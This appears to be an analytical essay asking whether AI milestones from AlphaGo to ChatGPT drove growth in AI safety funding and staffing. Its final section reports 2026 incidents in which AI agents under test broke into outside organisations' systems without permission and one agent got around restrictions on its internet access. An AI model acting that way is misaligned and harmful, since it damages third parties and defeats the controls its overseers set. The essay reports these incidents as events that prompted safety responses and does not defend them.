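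It is almost certainly a coincidence that the award to Georgetown's centre came in the same month that DeepMind revealed AlphaStar's victories. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy dates the award to January 2019. DeepMind revealed the victories on 24 January, so the award could have followed by a week at most. Before recommending the grant, Open Philanthropy had spoken to several leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about the centre's director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Matheny had also recruited a founding team. Open Philanthropy does not say when this planning began, but it must have started before the broadcast, and the foundation had already counted the grant in its review of 2018.

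OpenAI Five's matches in August 2018 were early enough to have influenced the grant, but Open Philanthropy gave other reasons for it. It thought that officials would face more and more decisions about AI, and that many people in national security cared too much about having the most advanced technology and too little about accidents. It also thought Matheny was unusually well qualified to lead the centre. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had been running MIRI in 2013 and already believed before the matches that AI could be dangerous.

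The Georgetown grant is therefore not evidence of a response to either system, and neither is MIRI's higher spending in 2018 and 2019, which came from money it already had. One of the games may still have led a few people to take a job in AI safety or donate to it, but GPT-2 appeared so close in time that only a statement from them naming the game could show this.

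## AlphaFold and the role of the domain

Winning at *StarCraft II* helps nobody outside the game, so people could easily treat the victories of 2019 as entertainment. AlphaFold, by contrast, made rapid progress on a problem biologists had struggled with for decades. Safety work grew in 2020 and 2021, but no record links that growth to AlphaFold. One proposed explanation is that people may not see a success in a specialised and beneficial domain as a reason for safety work, however impressive it is.

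### Predicting the shape of a protein

Proteins do most of the work in living cells. Each one is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the order of the amino acids should fully determine the shape. Laboratories can measure shapes directly, but DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) explains that a single structure can take years of work and equipment worth millions of dollars. By 2020 biologists had about 180 million protein sequences on file but only about 170,000 structures.

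A computer can't find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could fold in 10³⁰⁰ ways, though some proteins fold within milliseconds. A machine that tested a billion billion shapes a second would need 10²⁸² seconds to try them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

AlphaFold 2, the version of 2020, relies on patterns in known proteins:

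1. The program searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they are probably close together in the folded protein.
2. A neural network works on these aligned sequences and on a second set of numbers describing each pair of amino acids. It passes information back and forth between the two, using a technique called attention to weigh which parts matter most to each other.
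3. The network converts the result into a three-dimensional shape and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

DeepMind trained the network on the 170,000 known protein structures and many protein sequences of unknown structure. Training took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, which DeepMind called modest compared with what other leading AI systems used at the time.

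### The scores and what they mean

CASP, the contest in which AlphaFold competed, is a blind test. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have only just measured, or are still measuring, and the teams submit predictions before anyone publishes the answers. The main score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. To calculate the usual version, assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of the right place. (An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The score is the average of the four:

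GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

A prediction with 80% of its amino acids within 1 angstrom, 92% within 2, 98% within 4 and all within 8 would score 92.5. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, considers a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory results.

The first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a median score of about 59 on the hardest proteins, those with no similar known structure to copy from. Its successor scored 87.0 on these in 2020, cutting the distance from a perfect score by about two-thirds, and 92.4 across all proteins. The next best entry in 2020 scored about 62 on the hardest proteins, 25 points behind, so the rest of the field had only just passed the first AlphaFold. Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* puts the number of other teams at around 100.

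Some specialists objected to calling AlphaFold a solution. The blog post *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding* (2020) appeared two days after the announcement. DeepMind itself listed several open problems, including how proteins join into larger complexes and how they interact with DNA or small molecules such as drugs.

The results soon became useful to people unfamiliar with CASP. By August 2021 DeepMind had published predictions for almost 99% of human proteins, according to ICR's *Reflecting on DeepMind's AlphaFold artificial intelligence success* (2021). A year later the public database covered nearly every known protein, more than 200 million in total. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why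 scientists aren't alarmed*. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins by computer.

AlphaFold also received plenty of attention. Dynamically Typed, a machine learning newsletter, waited for the excitement to die down before covering it. By then, *Nature* and the *New York Times* had run glowing features, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had praised AlphaFold, a competitor's work.

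### The argument from domain

The explanation can be set out as an argument with a hidden step, which is the third premise here:

1. People fund or join AI safety work when they see evidence that AI is becoming general or hard to control.
2. AlphaFold is a specialised predictor with no goals of its own.
3. A specialised predictor with no goals is not evidence that AI is becoming general or hard to control.
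4. AlphaFold therefore gave people no reason to fund or join AI safety work.

The first premise is too strong. Huw Price's and Nick Bostrom's arguments didn't depend on recent results, so someone who accepted either could act without waiting for a general system. AlphaGo also counts against the premise, because it could only play Go, yet people credit it with drawing others into the field. If they are right, evidence of generality is only one of several things that lead people to take up safety work.

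The second premise is sound. AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence, predicts its shape and stops. It doesn't choose which proteins to study or act to get its predictions accepted. It also receives no rewards while biologists use it, so it can't learn to avoid being switched off.

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. A narrow system can be evidence about its methods, which may work in other domains. Attention, for example, is also the central technique in GPT-3. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, took this broader view in his newsletter a week after the announcement (Clark, 2020, *Import AI 226*). He called the result profound and expected researchers to explore many basic scientific questions by putting large amounts of computing power into systems that learn to imitate natural processes.

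DeepMind's team had built a network specifically for proteins, it depended on thousands of structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and the team could score its success exactly. Few of the tasks that worry safety researchers have all of these advantages, so AlphaFold is weaker evidence about them than its scores suggest. The low cost of training could mean that powerful results were becoming cheap, or that a clever design for one problem had replaced computing power that a general system would still need.

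### What safety writers made of it

On the day of the CASP announcement, adamShimi (2020), in *[Linkpost] AlphaFold*, posted a link to it on LessWrong and asked what others thought. He suggested that the result was a useful application that did not really advance AI's capabilities, and so was good news even for safety. In the comments he contrasted it with GPT-3, which he thought directly increased the risk from AI.

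The replies were more divided than the domain explanation would predict:

- One commenter thought that AlphaFold had little direct bearing on existential risk, but saw it as another reason to expect powerful AI sooner, much like AlphaGo.
- Another predicted that it would attract talent and money to AI in general, and so bring forward the arrival of superintelligence.
- A third pointed out that progress in bioengineering could make biological weapons easier to create.
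- A fourth expected it to make little difference to biology or medicine, because scientists mostly need to know how fast a protein's reactions run and can measure that directly. He still found it interesting as a result in AI.

adamShimi accepted that drawing more people into AI was probably a real problem. But every AI advance has that effect, he answered, and if advances were going to happen anyway he preferred ones that also did some good.

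Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected since at least 2008 that a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He later pointed to AlphaFold 2 as proof that a much weaker system could do it. The result supported his view that very capable AI could do things in biology that sceptics thought impossible. Other writers replied that predicting the structures of natural proteins is much easier than inventing new proteins to order.

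Yudkowsky didn't expect AlphaFold to change much by itself. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he wrote that neither version had had much effect on the real world. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. He also warned against imagining that some big event would prove safety advocates right and make everyone else pay attention. AlphaFold is consistent with that warning, because it produced no visible growth in AI safety work.

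These are the views of a few people who wrote about AI in public, and donors may have thought differently. Still, they show that some safety-minded readers rejected the third premise and took a specialised biology program as a sign of faster progress. None of the commenters said they would give money or change jobs as a result. The domain may therefore have affected people's sense of urgency more than their beliefs.

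Clark's newsletter supports this reading. The same issue covered a new database of AI accidents, a police ban on commercial face recognition, and Google's dispute with the researcher Timnit Gebru over a paper on the risks of large language models. All of these involved systems that companies or police forces were already using on people. AlphaFold was the top item in the issue, but purely as a scientific achievement. Timelines Wiki's yearly highlights likewise connect GPT-2 and GPT-3 with debate about safety, but the highlights for 2018 to 2021 don't mention AlphaFold.

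### Three properties in one word

"Domain" combines at least three properties: how many kinds of task a system can do, whether it acts by choosing one step after another in pursuit of a result or only answers the question put to it, and whether its use looks beneficial. AlphaFold is narrow, doesn't act and looks beneficial, so its history alone can't show which of these properties mattered. Comparing it with the other milestones helps to separate them.

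| System | How general | Does it act? | Does its use look beneficial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | One kind of quiz | Barely; it chose when to buzz | Yes, apart from fears about jobs |
| AlexNet | One task, though its method soon spread | No | Fairly neutral |
| OpenAI Five and AlphaStar | One game each | Yes, thousands of times a game | Fairly neutral |
| AlphaFold | One task | No | Yes, strongly |

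AlphaFold predicted protein structures rather than taking actions, and it had an obvious medical benefit. Both features could have reduced the reaction to it, but neither is needed to explain why a milestone had no visible effect. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar took actions in games and had no obvious medical benefit, and they produced no visible growth in AI safety work either.

All of these systems were narrow, so generality is the most promising of the three explanations. GPT-3, which was much more general, fits this explanation. AlphaGo doesn't, because it was as narrow as AlphaStar and acted in much the same way. Generality may make a response more likely, but it apparently isn't necessary.

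The benefit to medicine probably shaped the public discussion more than anything else. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *DeepMind's protein folding solution* dismisses victories at games and GPT-3 as having little social significance, but says AlphaFold 2 settled any doubt that machine learning could greatly help human progress. DeepMind had encouraged this view for years. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reports that Hassabis had always described the games as stepping stones to AI that helps people understand the world. According to Fortune (2020), he had raised the protein problem four years earlier with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team.

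A system's usefulness is very weak evidence about whether a later, more capable one would be safe, but it changes what a worried person would have to argue. Trying to slow down work on game-playing programs would have upset some players and engineers, while objecting to AlphaFold would have seemed like objecting to new medicines.

The distinction between specialised and general systems has since become less clear in DeepMind's work. By the summer of 2026 the company had broken up the AlphaFold team and moved many of its members to other projects. The Next Web reports that DeepMind is moving from assigning one team to each scientific problem to using systems built on Gemini, its general-purpose model, which are meant to assist scientists and automate parts of research. A future breakthrough in biology may well come from a system that can also write software and carry out long tasks, in which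 case the domain explanation would no longer apply.

### A response under the name of biosecurity

AlphaFold may have produced concern in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents, rather than in AI safety. A biologist worried about AlphaFold would be more likely to think of people misusing such tools than of a program escaping human control. Any resulting money or staff might then appear in the accounts of biosecurity organisations rather than MIRI's.

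Protein designers, who look for proteins that perform a chosen function, did begin to organise. In October 2023 David Baker's institute held a summit on the safety of AI in their field. Academics, companies, philanthropic groups and the White House science office took part, according to UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design holds AI safety summit*. The White House issued its executive order on AI days later, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*. An order of that size takes months to draft, so the summit can't have prompted it.

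The discussions led to a public statement in March 2024, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). It had 154 signatures a week after its release, according to *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) by Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that share software for modelling proteins. More than 170 heads of research teams eventually signed. Their promises include reporting worrying research and buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders to industry standards, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*.

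The signatories of the pledge wrote that the benefits of current AI for protein design far outweighed the potential for harm. DailyAI's *Researchers create voluntary safety rules for AI protein design* (2024) quotes them as saying they acted anyway because "anticipated advances" might require a new approach to managing risk.

In January 2025, members of Rosetta Commons responded to a US government request for views on the safety of AI models for chemistry and biology. They drew on a survey and on meetings held in Washington and Copenhagen in 2024. The request covered models that help to analyse, predict or generate biological sequences, structures or functions (Rosetta Commons, 2025), which includes AlphaFold.

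A public event and a workshop on AI and biosecurity took place the same month. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) lists partners including CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The resulting recommendations, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, were addressed to funders and policy officials as well as scientists. They included making the screening of DNA orders more robust against AI-designed sequences.

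### How much of this came from AlphaFold

AlphaFold probably had little influence on the 2024 statement, though its influence is hard to measure. The statement opens by discussing AI for protein design in general. According to GeekWire, DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories, although Google had its own AI principles. Baker's institute, which started the initiative, had been designing proteins since well before AlphaFold 2.

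The dates also complicate the case. The response window for AlphaFold's public release runs to the end of 2023, which includes the summit but not the commitments. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by the time of the summit governments and companies were widely discussing the dangers of AI. Protein designers may have been responding to that discussion as much as to progress in their own field.

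General-purpose language models prompted some of the best-known measures of 2025. In May, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training obtain biological or other weapons of mass destruction. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed that institutions with federal research funding use only DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers, which is close to what the protein designers had promised. The plan justified this by what AI in general might do in biology, not by the ability to predict protein structures.

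The clearest safety measure to follow from AlphaFold was internal to DeepMind. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the company had carried out a comprehensive consultation before releasing the model. If so, AlphaFold led at least some people to spend time on its possible harms before 2024. But a company's review of its own product would not have appeared in any funding or staffing records for AI safety.

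Even the wider biosecurity effort only partly counts as growth in AI safety work. Signing a pledge doesn't add staff, and a workshop may last only a day. Screening DNA orders also guards against people who don't use AI. Some paid work on preventing severe harm from biological AI appeared after AlphaFold, but there is stronger evidence linking it to protein design and language models than to AlphaFold.

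## AlphaGo, GPT-3, ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026 as comparison cases

People often credit AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT with the growth of AI safety work, but the evidence is not much better than the little that links AlphaFold to later biosecurity work. A milestone that produced no visible growth is only informative if other milestones did bring in money and staff. AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT should therefore meet the same standard as AlphaFold. Some measure of safety work must have risen by more than usual within the response window, and a statement from a funder or founder, or similarly strong evidence, must connect the rise to the event.

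### How AlphaGo won

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March an improved version beat Lee Sedol, a far stronger player, by four games to one. The LessWrong discussion *[Link] AlphaGo*, which began before the match with Lee, goes through much of the training:

1. A neural network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 160,000 recorded games containing 29 million positions. It made 340 million updates on 16 positions each, so it saw the average position nearly 190 times.
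2. The network then played about 1.3 million games against versions of itself. After each game, the training algorithm made every move by the winner more likely and every move by the loser less likely.
3. A second network learned to estimate who was winning from the position on the board.
4. During a real game, the program explored possible continuations and spent most of its time on those that the two networks rated highly. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had already used for about ten years.

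AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, or all but about one in 500.

### A sign of short timelines, or a good Go program

On the day of the January announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo's result was a sign that little time remained before very powerful AI. He warned that people outside the field are easily alarmed by the wrong things, and said that Deep Blue's victory at chess and robotic cars were not such signs.

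His reasoning was mainly about intelligence rather than Go. Strong Go players choose moves largely by intuition built up through practice, which the search methods that worked for chess had failed to reproduce. He argued that if a fairly general learning algorithm could acquire that intuition, human intelligence might be less complicated than people thought, and existing algorithms might already capture an important part of it. He also thought the result had come at least ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go. He said he had named this kind of result as a warning sign beforehand, but only in private conversation, so nobody else could check.

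Some readers objected that people could have made the same argument about checkers or chess, when searching through many possible moves looked like the core of intelligence. Humans presumably use the same brain for chess and Go, yet computers' success at chess had not quickly led to success at Go. A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that the brain uses similar circuitry for vision and most other thinking, so a method that had mastered images and then Go might soon master much more. A critic answered that a laptop also runs spreadsheets and video games on the same circuits, but nobody infers from this that the two programs are alike.

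In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, John Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, called mastering Go a great accomplishment but thought the public discussion badly overstated it. Tree search was known to work unusually well for Go, so he saw no guarantee that the same approach would extend even to other board games. He pointed to DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had done poorly on about a quarter of its games. He suspected that it explored only by making small random changes to what it already did, and so could not find strategies that needed a long series of unfamiliar steps. He worried that inflated claims would lead to disappointment and damage the field.

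OpenAI Five and AlphaStar later settled part of this disagreement. Both learned to play games with hidden information and thousands of decisions, without AlphaGo's tree search, so the learning methods extended well beyond Go. But Langford was also right about exploration. AlphaStar did very badly when DeepMind trained it without human games to imitate, and OpenAI had to reward its system for many small achievements along the way.

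One commenter in the LessWrong discussion considered AlphaGo and AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet result equally indicative of near-term AI. If that is right, people who reacted only to AlphaGo were not responding to stronger evidence, but a win over a famous Go champion is easier to appreciate than a lower error rate.

Yudkowsky already worked on AI risk full time, so his alarm at AlphaGo could not directly add anyone to the field. His post shows that AlphaGo affected at least one expert's sense of urgency, but it would count as a trigger only if AlphaGo had changed what donors and employers did.

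### The growth of 2016 and 2017

Estimated spending on AI safety doubled in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match with Lee, but AI Impacts attributes that growth mainly to Future of Life Institute grants and to hiring by companies. The institute had awarded the grants in 2015, before DeepMind announced any result against a professional player.

Because grant money takes time to spend, AI Impacts counted 37% of it in 2016. If only half of the $10 million programme had gone out in the first round, researchers would have spent this much that year:

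0.37 × $5 million = $1.85 million

The field's spending rose by $3.28 million that year, so grants that predate AlphaGo would account for more than half of it.

An effect on company hiring is harder to rule out, because most of DeepMind's new safety researchers arrived at the very end of 2016. AlphaGo may have helped DeepMind recruit, or persuaded its managers that safety deserved more staff. But several key researchers came to DeepMind and OpenAI from organisations that already worked on AI safety, so AlphaGo did not introduce them to the subject. Spending on AI strategy, which depended less on company salaries, grew by only about 20%.

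Contributions to MIRI rose more sharply, growing by 157% in 2017, well above the 90% needed to stand out from their normal variation. Over AlphaGo's whole window, they grew to about three and a half times their 2015 level, from $1.58 million to $5.52 million in 2018. That is just short of the nearly fourfold rise the same method requires over three years. AlphaGo's record is still much stronger than Watson's or AlexNet's.

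The growth in donations to MIRI in 2017 can't be attributed to AlphaGo. Some of the larger gifts came in cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency prices rose enormously that year, so some donors had far more to give regardless of AlphaGo. AlphaGo might have influenced how they used their new wealth, but without a statement from a donor, the timing alone doesn't show whether it did.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI in 2016

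The most important test of whether AlphaGo increased AI safety work is Open Philanthropy, which made AI risk a major priority in 2016 and became the field's largest funder. Holden Karnofsky, who led that decision, published unusually detailed reasons for it.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argues from the foundation's three usual criteria and doesn't mention AlphaGo. He considered the cause important because he saw at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution. He considered it neglected because most AI researchers worked on other things, and tractable because researchers could already study problems such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward signal.

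*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a companion piece about the 20-year forecast, lists AlphaGo among recent advances that had impressed researchers, alongside image recognition, speech recognition and the spread of deep learning to new tasks. Karnofsky calls it "debatable" whether AlphaGo's performance should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware had gone into it.

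The same list gives AlexNet at least as much weight. It describes a 2012 breakthrough that cut the image recognition error rate by about three times as many percentage points as in a typical year. The foundation deliberately left out results that might seem significant to the public but had not impressed researchers, and Karnofsky gives Watson's *Jeopardy!* win as an example.

Some of the best evidence that AlexNet had a delayed effect is that a major funder cited it four years later as one reason to think deep learning might apply very broadly. AlexNet was only a small part of the case, though. Karnofsky, writing for the funder, gave more weight to long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had tried to list the main unsolved problems in AI. The list did not seem especially long, and none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial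 and error.

The order of events also counts against AlphaGo. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky describes how he went from sceptic to supporter:

- **Before 2013:** he took the lack of endorsements from AI experts as a sign that they had strong arguments against MIRI's views.
- **2013:** he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He began to suspect that most researchers had no such arguments and simply hadn't thought much about the subject.
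- **2014:** Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern, and the published criticisms seemed weak.
- **Early 2015:** reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had assumed did not exist.
- **During 2015:** the foundation helped to pay for the institute's grants, and he came to expect powerful AI much sooner than before.

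All of this happened before the AlphaGo announcement. Karnofsky credits growing excitement about deep learning and reinforcement learning with part of his change of mind, but says the most important factor was a change in how he interpreted the experts' silence. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an outside account consistent with his, reports that the Future of Life Institute helped persuade him, and that this led to the foundation's grant for Russell's new centre at Berkeley. The grant was $5.5 million, nearly three-quarters of what the foundation had given to the cause by then, according to a summary of the same article.

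Karnofsky started investigating AI risk in January 2014, and a public document from that June records his hope to make it a priority if his suspicions proved right. His investigation was two years old when AlphaGo played its televised match, so the match cannot have prompted it and at most made his final decision a little easier. These dates don't depend on his later explanation, in which he may have misremembered what persuaded him or preferred reasons that sounded more considered than excitement over a match.

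AlphaGo's reputation for triggering growth in AI safety work seems largely undeserved where funding is concerned. AlphaStar's failure to bring in new donors is much less puzzling if AlphaGo, an equally narrow program that came first and won more convincingly, brought in few identifiable ones.

### GPT-3 and the organisations of 2021

GPT-3 looks more likely than AlphaGo to have led to growth in safety work. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and within about 18 months Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research had all started work. Unlike AlphaGo, GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of task, mainly because OpenAI had given it 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2.

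Anthropic has the clearest connection. In an interview transcript published by Fortune, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei traces the company to a group inside OpenAI. He said that "in the wake of making GPT-2 and GPT-3", the group came to believe two things more strongly than most of their colleagues: that language models would keep improving almost without limit as developers added computing power, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so somebody had to work on safety separately.

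Amodei, a founder, named GPT-3 himself, and no one has offered a similar founder's statement for AlphaStar or AlphaFold. His statement supports only a limited conclusion, because he also named GPT-2 and was talking about the experience of building the systems. His group had watched performance improve with size long before the public saw the results, so they learned very little from the May 2020 announcement.

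According to The Decoder, Amodei has also said that he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements. They made the key decisions about governance, safety and the release of models even though he was in charge of the GPT-3 project. The two accounts are compatible. GPT-3 can explain why the group thought safety was urgent, and the loss of trust explains why they pursued it at a new company. If they had trusted OpenAI's leaders, the same beliefs might have produced a larger safety team there and no new organisation to count.

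Dario Amodei was working on AI safety well before GPT-3. In 2016 he advised Holden Karnofsky on the future of AI and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. When he and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI, their move added no one to the field at first. Anthropic contributed to the field's growth later, by hiring people with money from investors who also wanted a commercial product.

The Alignment Research Center has a weaker connection to GPT-3. Before founding it, Paul Christiano had worked for years on how to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2016 Karnofsky listed a series of Christiano's blog posts among the promising lines of technical research. GPT-3 may have affected when Christiano left OpenAI or which problems he chose, but showing that would require a statement from him. His earlier work is enough to explain why he wanted to work on the subject full time.

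Redwood Research falls somewhere between the two. By October 2021 it had ten staff and described itself as an applied laboratory working to make AI systems behave as intended. Its first research project, begun that August, was to train a language model to continue short stories without ever describing an injury. Nobody could have done that usefully before language models could write plausible stories, so Redwood's work depended on the kind of progress GPT-3 represented.

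Redwood Research's money came from people who were already convinced that AI safety mattered. Open Philanthropy had given it over $9.4 million by July 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, had given nearly $1.3 million, according to EA Forum's *Redwood Research*. Karnofsky and Christiano both sat on Redwood's board, and Buck Shlegeris, one of its leaders, had previously worked at MIRI.

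GPT-3 thus partly passes the test. It helped shape Anthropic's founding beliefs and gave Redwood something to study. But most of the people who responded were already safety researchers or funders, and many had inside knowledge of the technology. There is little sign that newcomers read about GPT-3 in 2020 and started giving money.

### ChatGPT and the response of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a modest technical advance, since its model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, a refinement of GPT-3, and developers could already pay to use similar models. OpenAI had trained this one to hold a conversation and put it on a free website. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within about two months.

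ChatGPT barely qualifies as a capability milestone under the definition used here, because it did little that earlier systems had not done. It changed who could see what these systems did. Someone who read about GPT-3 in 2020 had to trust other people's examples, but in 2023 that person could ask ChatGPT their own questions.

The reaction was much larger than anything that followed the earlier milestones:

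- **March 2023:** the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, then about a week old.
- **April 2023:** the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that chatbots use.
- **May 2023:** the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, signed it along with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.
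- **November 2023:** Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and the United States announced an institute of its own.

Many people at the time connected anxiety about AI with chatbots. Oreskovic (2023), writing in July, called anxiety about AI's dangers "a very 2023 problem" and attributed it to the rapid adoption of lifelike chatbots and image generators. That month, Fortune's interviewer asked Amodei what he was telling the American president and vice-president and the British prime minister, all of whom he had met. Amodei said he had urged them to plan for the systems that would exist in two years and to improve the science of measuring what a model can do. Such measurement became the main job of the new institutes.

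The British taskforce can almost be counted as growth in safety work caused by ChatGPT. The government's announcement named ChatGPT as an example of the technology it had in mind, and Britain had no comparable public programme before then. But the £100 million was also meant to build up the country's own AI industry, so not all of it was for safety. And GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a real advance in capability that the pause letter used as its threshold, so what people did after that date can't all be attributed to ChatGPT.

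Staff numbers show a change too, mostly outside technical research. The compiler of the 2025 headcount series found that growth in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, sped up around 2023. His yearly figures are a poor guide to dates, for the reasons already given, and he notes that a straight line from 2010 to 2025 also fits them well. It is safer to compare his two estimates of the field's current size, because he made each of them at the time:

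| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 FTEs | 600 FTEs | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 FTEs | 500 FTEs | 71% |

He included more organisations in 2025, so both growth rates are probably too high. The wider coverage alone would not explain why non-technical work grew so much faster. The number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. Governments had begun to ask questions about advanced AI, and most of the people who answer such questions are not programmers.

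### Philanthropy after ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX

Donations tell a less dramatic story. Published grant records give these estimates for AI safety grants by three established funders:

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | $13.2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | $4 million |
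| Total | $80.3 million | $80.8 million |

Total funding hardly changed between the first and second full years after ChatGPT, as Open Philanthropy's increase almost exactly offset the fall at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The totals count some money twice because Open Philanthropy gives to the Long-Term Future Fund.

The comparison with 2022 is more difficult because AI safety lost a funder around the time ChatGPT appeared. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund set up in February by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. The fund closed, and recipients had to return many of its later grants.

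Comparing total AI safety funding in 2022 and 2023 understates any effect ChatGPT had, because one large donor gave in 2022 and was gone by 2023. Suppose that donor gave $32 million in 2022, while all other funders gave $60 million and then responded to ChatGPT by giving $80 million the next year. The other funders' giving would have risen by a third, but the total would have fallen by 13%, from $92 million to $80 million. Anyone looking only at totals would conclude that ChatGPT had no effect or had put donors off.

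New types of funder are easier to identify. In October 2023 an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million AI safety fund, and in December OpenAI separately offered $10 million in grants. Together these paid out about $12.9 million in 2024, or 12% of an estimated $111 million in grants from all sources. The US National Science Foundation supplied another $10 million, although Open Philanthropy had paid for part of that programme.

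None of these totals include what companies spent on their own safety teams. One estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller British company, is $32 million a year (plausible range $19 million to $54 million). This is the number of safety researchers times their average salary, doubled to cover other costs. The doubling is a guess. MIRI's total costs were 1.6 times its wages and Redwood's were 3.3 times, and a company that trains large models for safety research could easily spend more on computing than either.

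ChatGPT is the most likely of the three to have set off visible growth, but that growth came mostly from governments and in policy work. Little of it would be visible if we looked only at established donors, as we have to for 2011 and 2012 because of the limited records. We can still be fairly confident that no growth followed Watson and AlexNet, since no government or company was running a safety programme of any size in those years.

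### Records and incidents in 2026

AI systems broke several records in 2026, and some of those systems caused harm at about the same time, so the two kinds of event can be compared within a single year.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. The best AI score was 0.5% in March. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The same model solved nearly all of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. No laboratory has announced moving staff or money into safety because of either score.

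The incidents had a quicker effect. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission during badly configured tests.

Anthropic responded in August by moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It also stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident in September, in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI stopped most work in which its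 most capable models used outside tools.

The incidents of 2026 caused sudden harm to somebody who could complain about it, which political scientists look for in a focusing event. Watson caused no such harm. The incidents also gave the companies a specific failure to fix, whereas a manager can't tell from a record score on a mathematics test which engineers to move or what they should do.

Capability also had some influence of its own. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI could respond to what the system was able to do because it had decided beforehand which level of ability would require stronger precautions, much as a donor in 2010 could have promised to give if a computer won *Jeopardy!*.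 But OpenAI had learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack less than three weeks earlier, and it may have applied its rules more strictly as a result.

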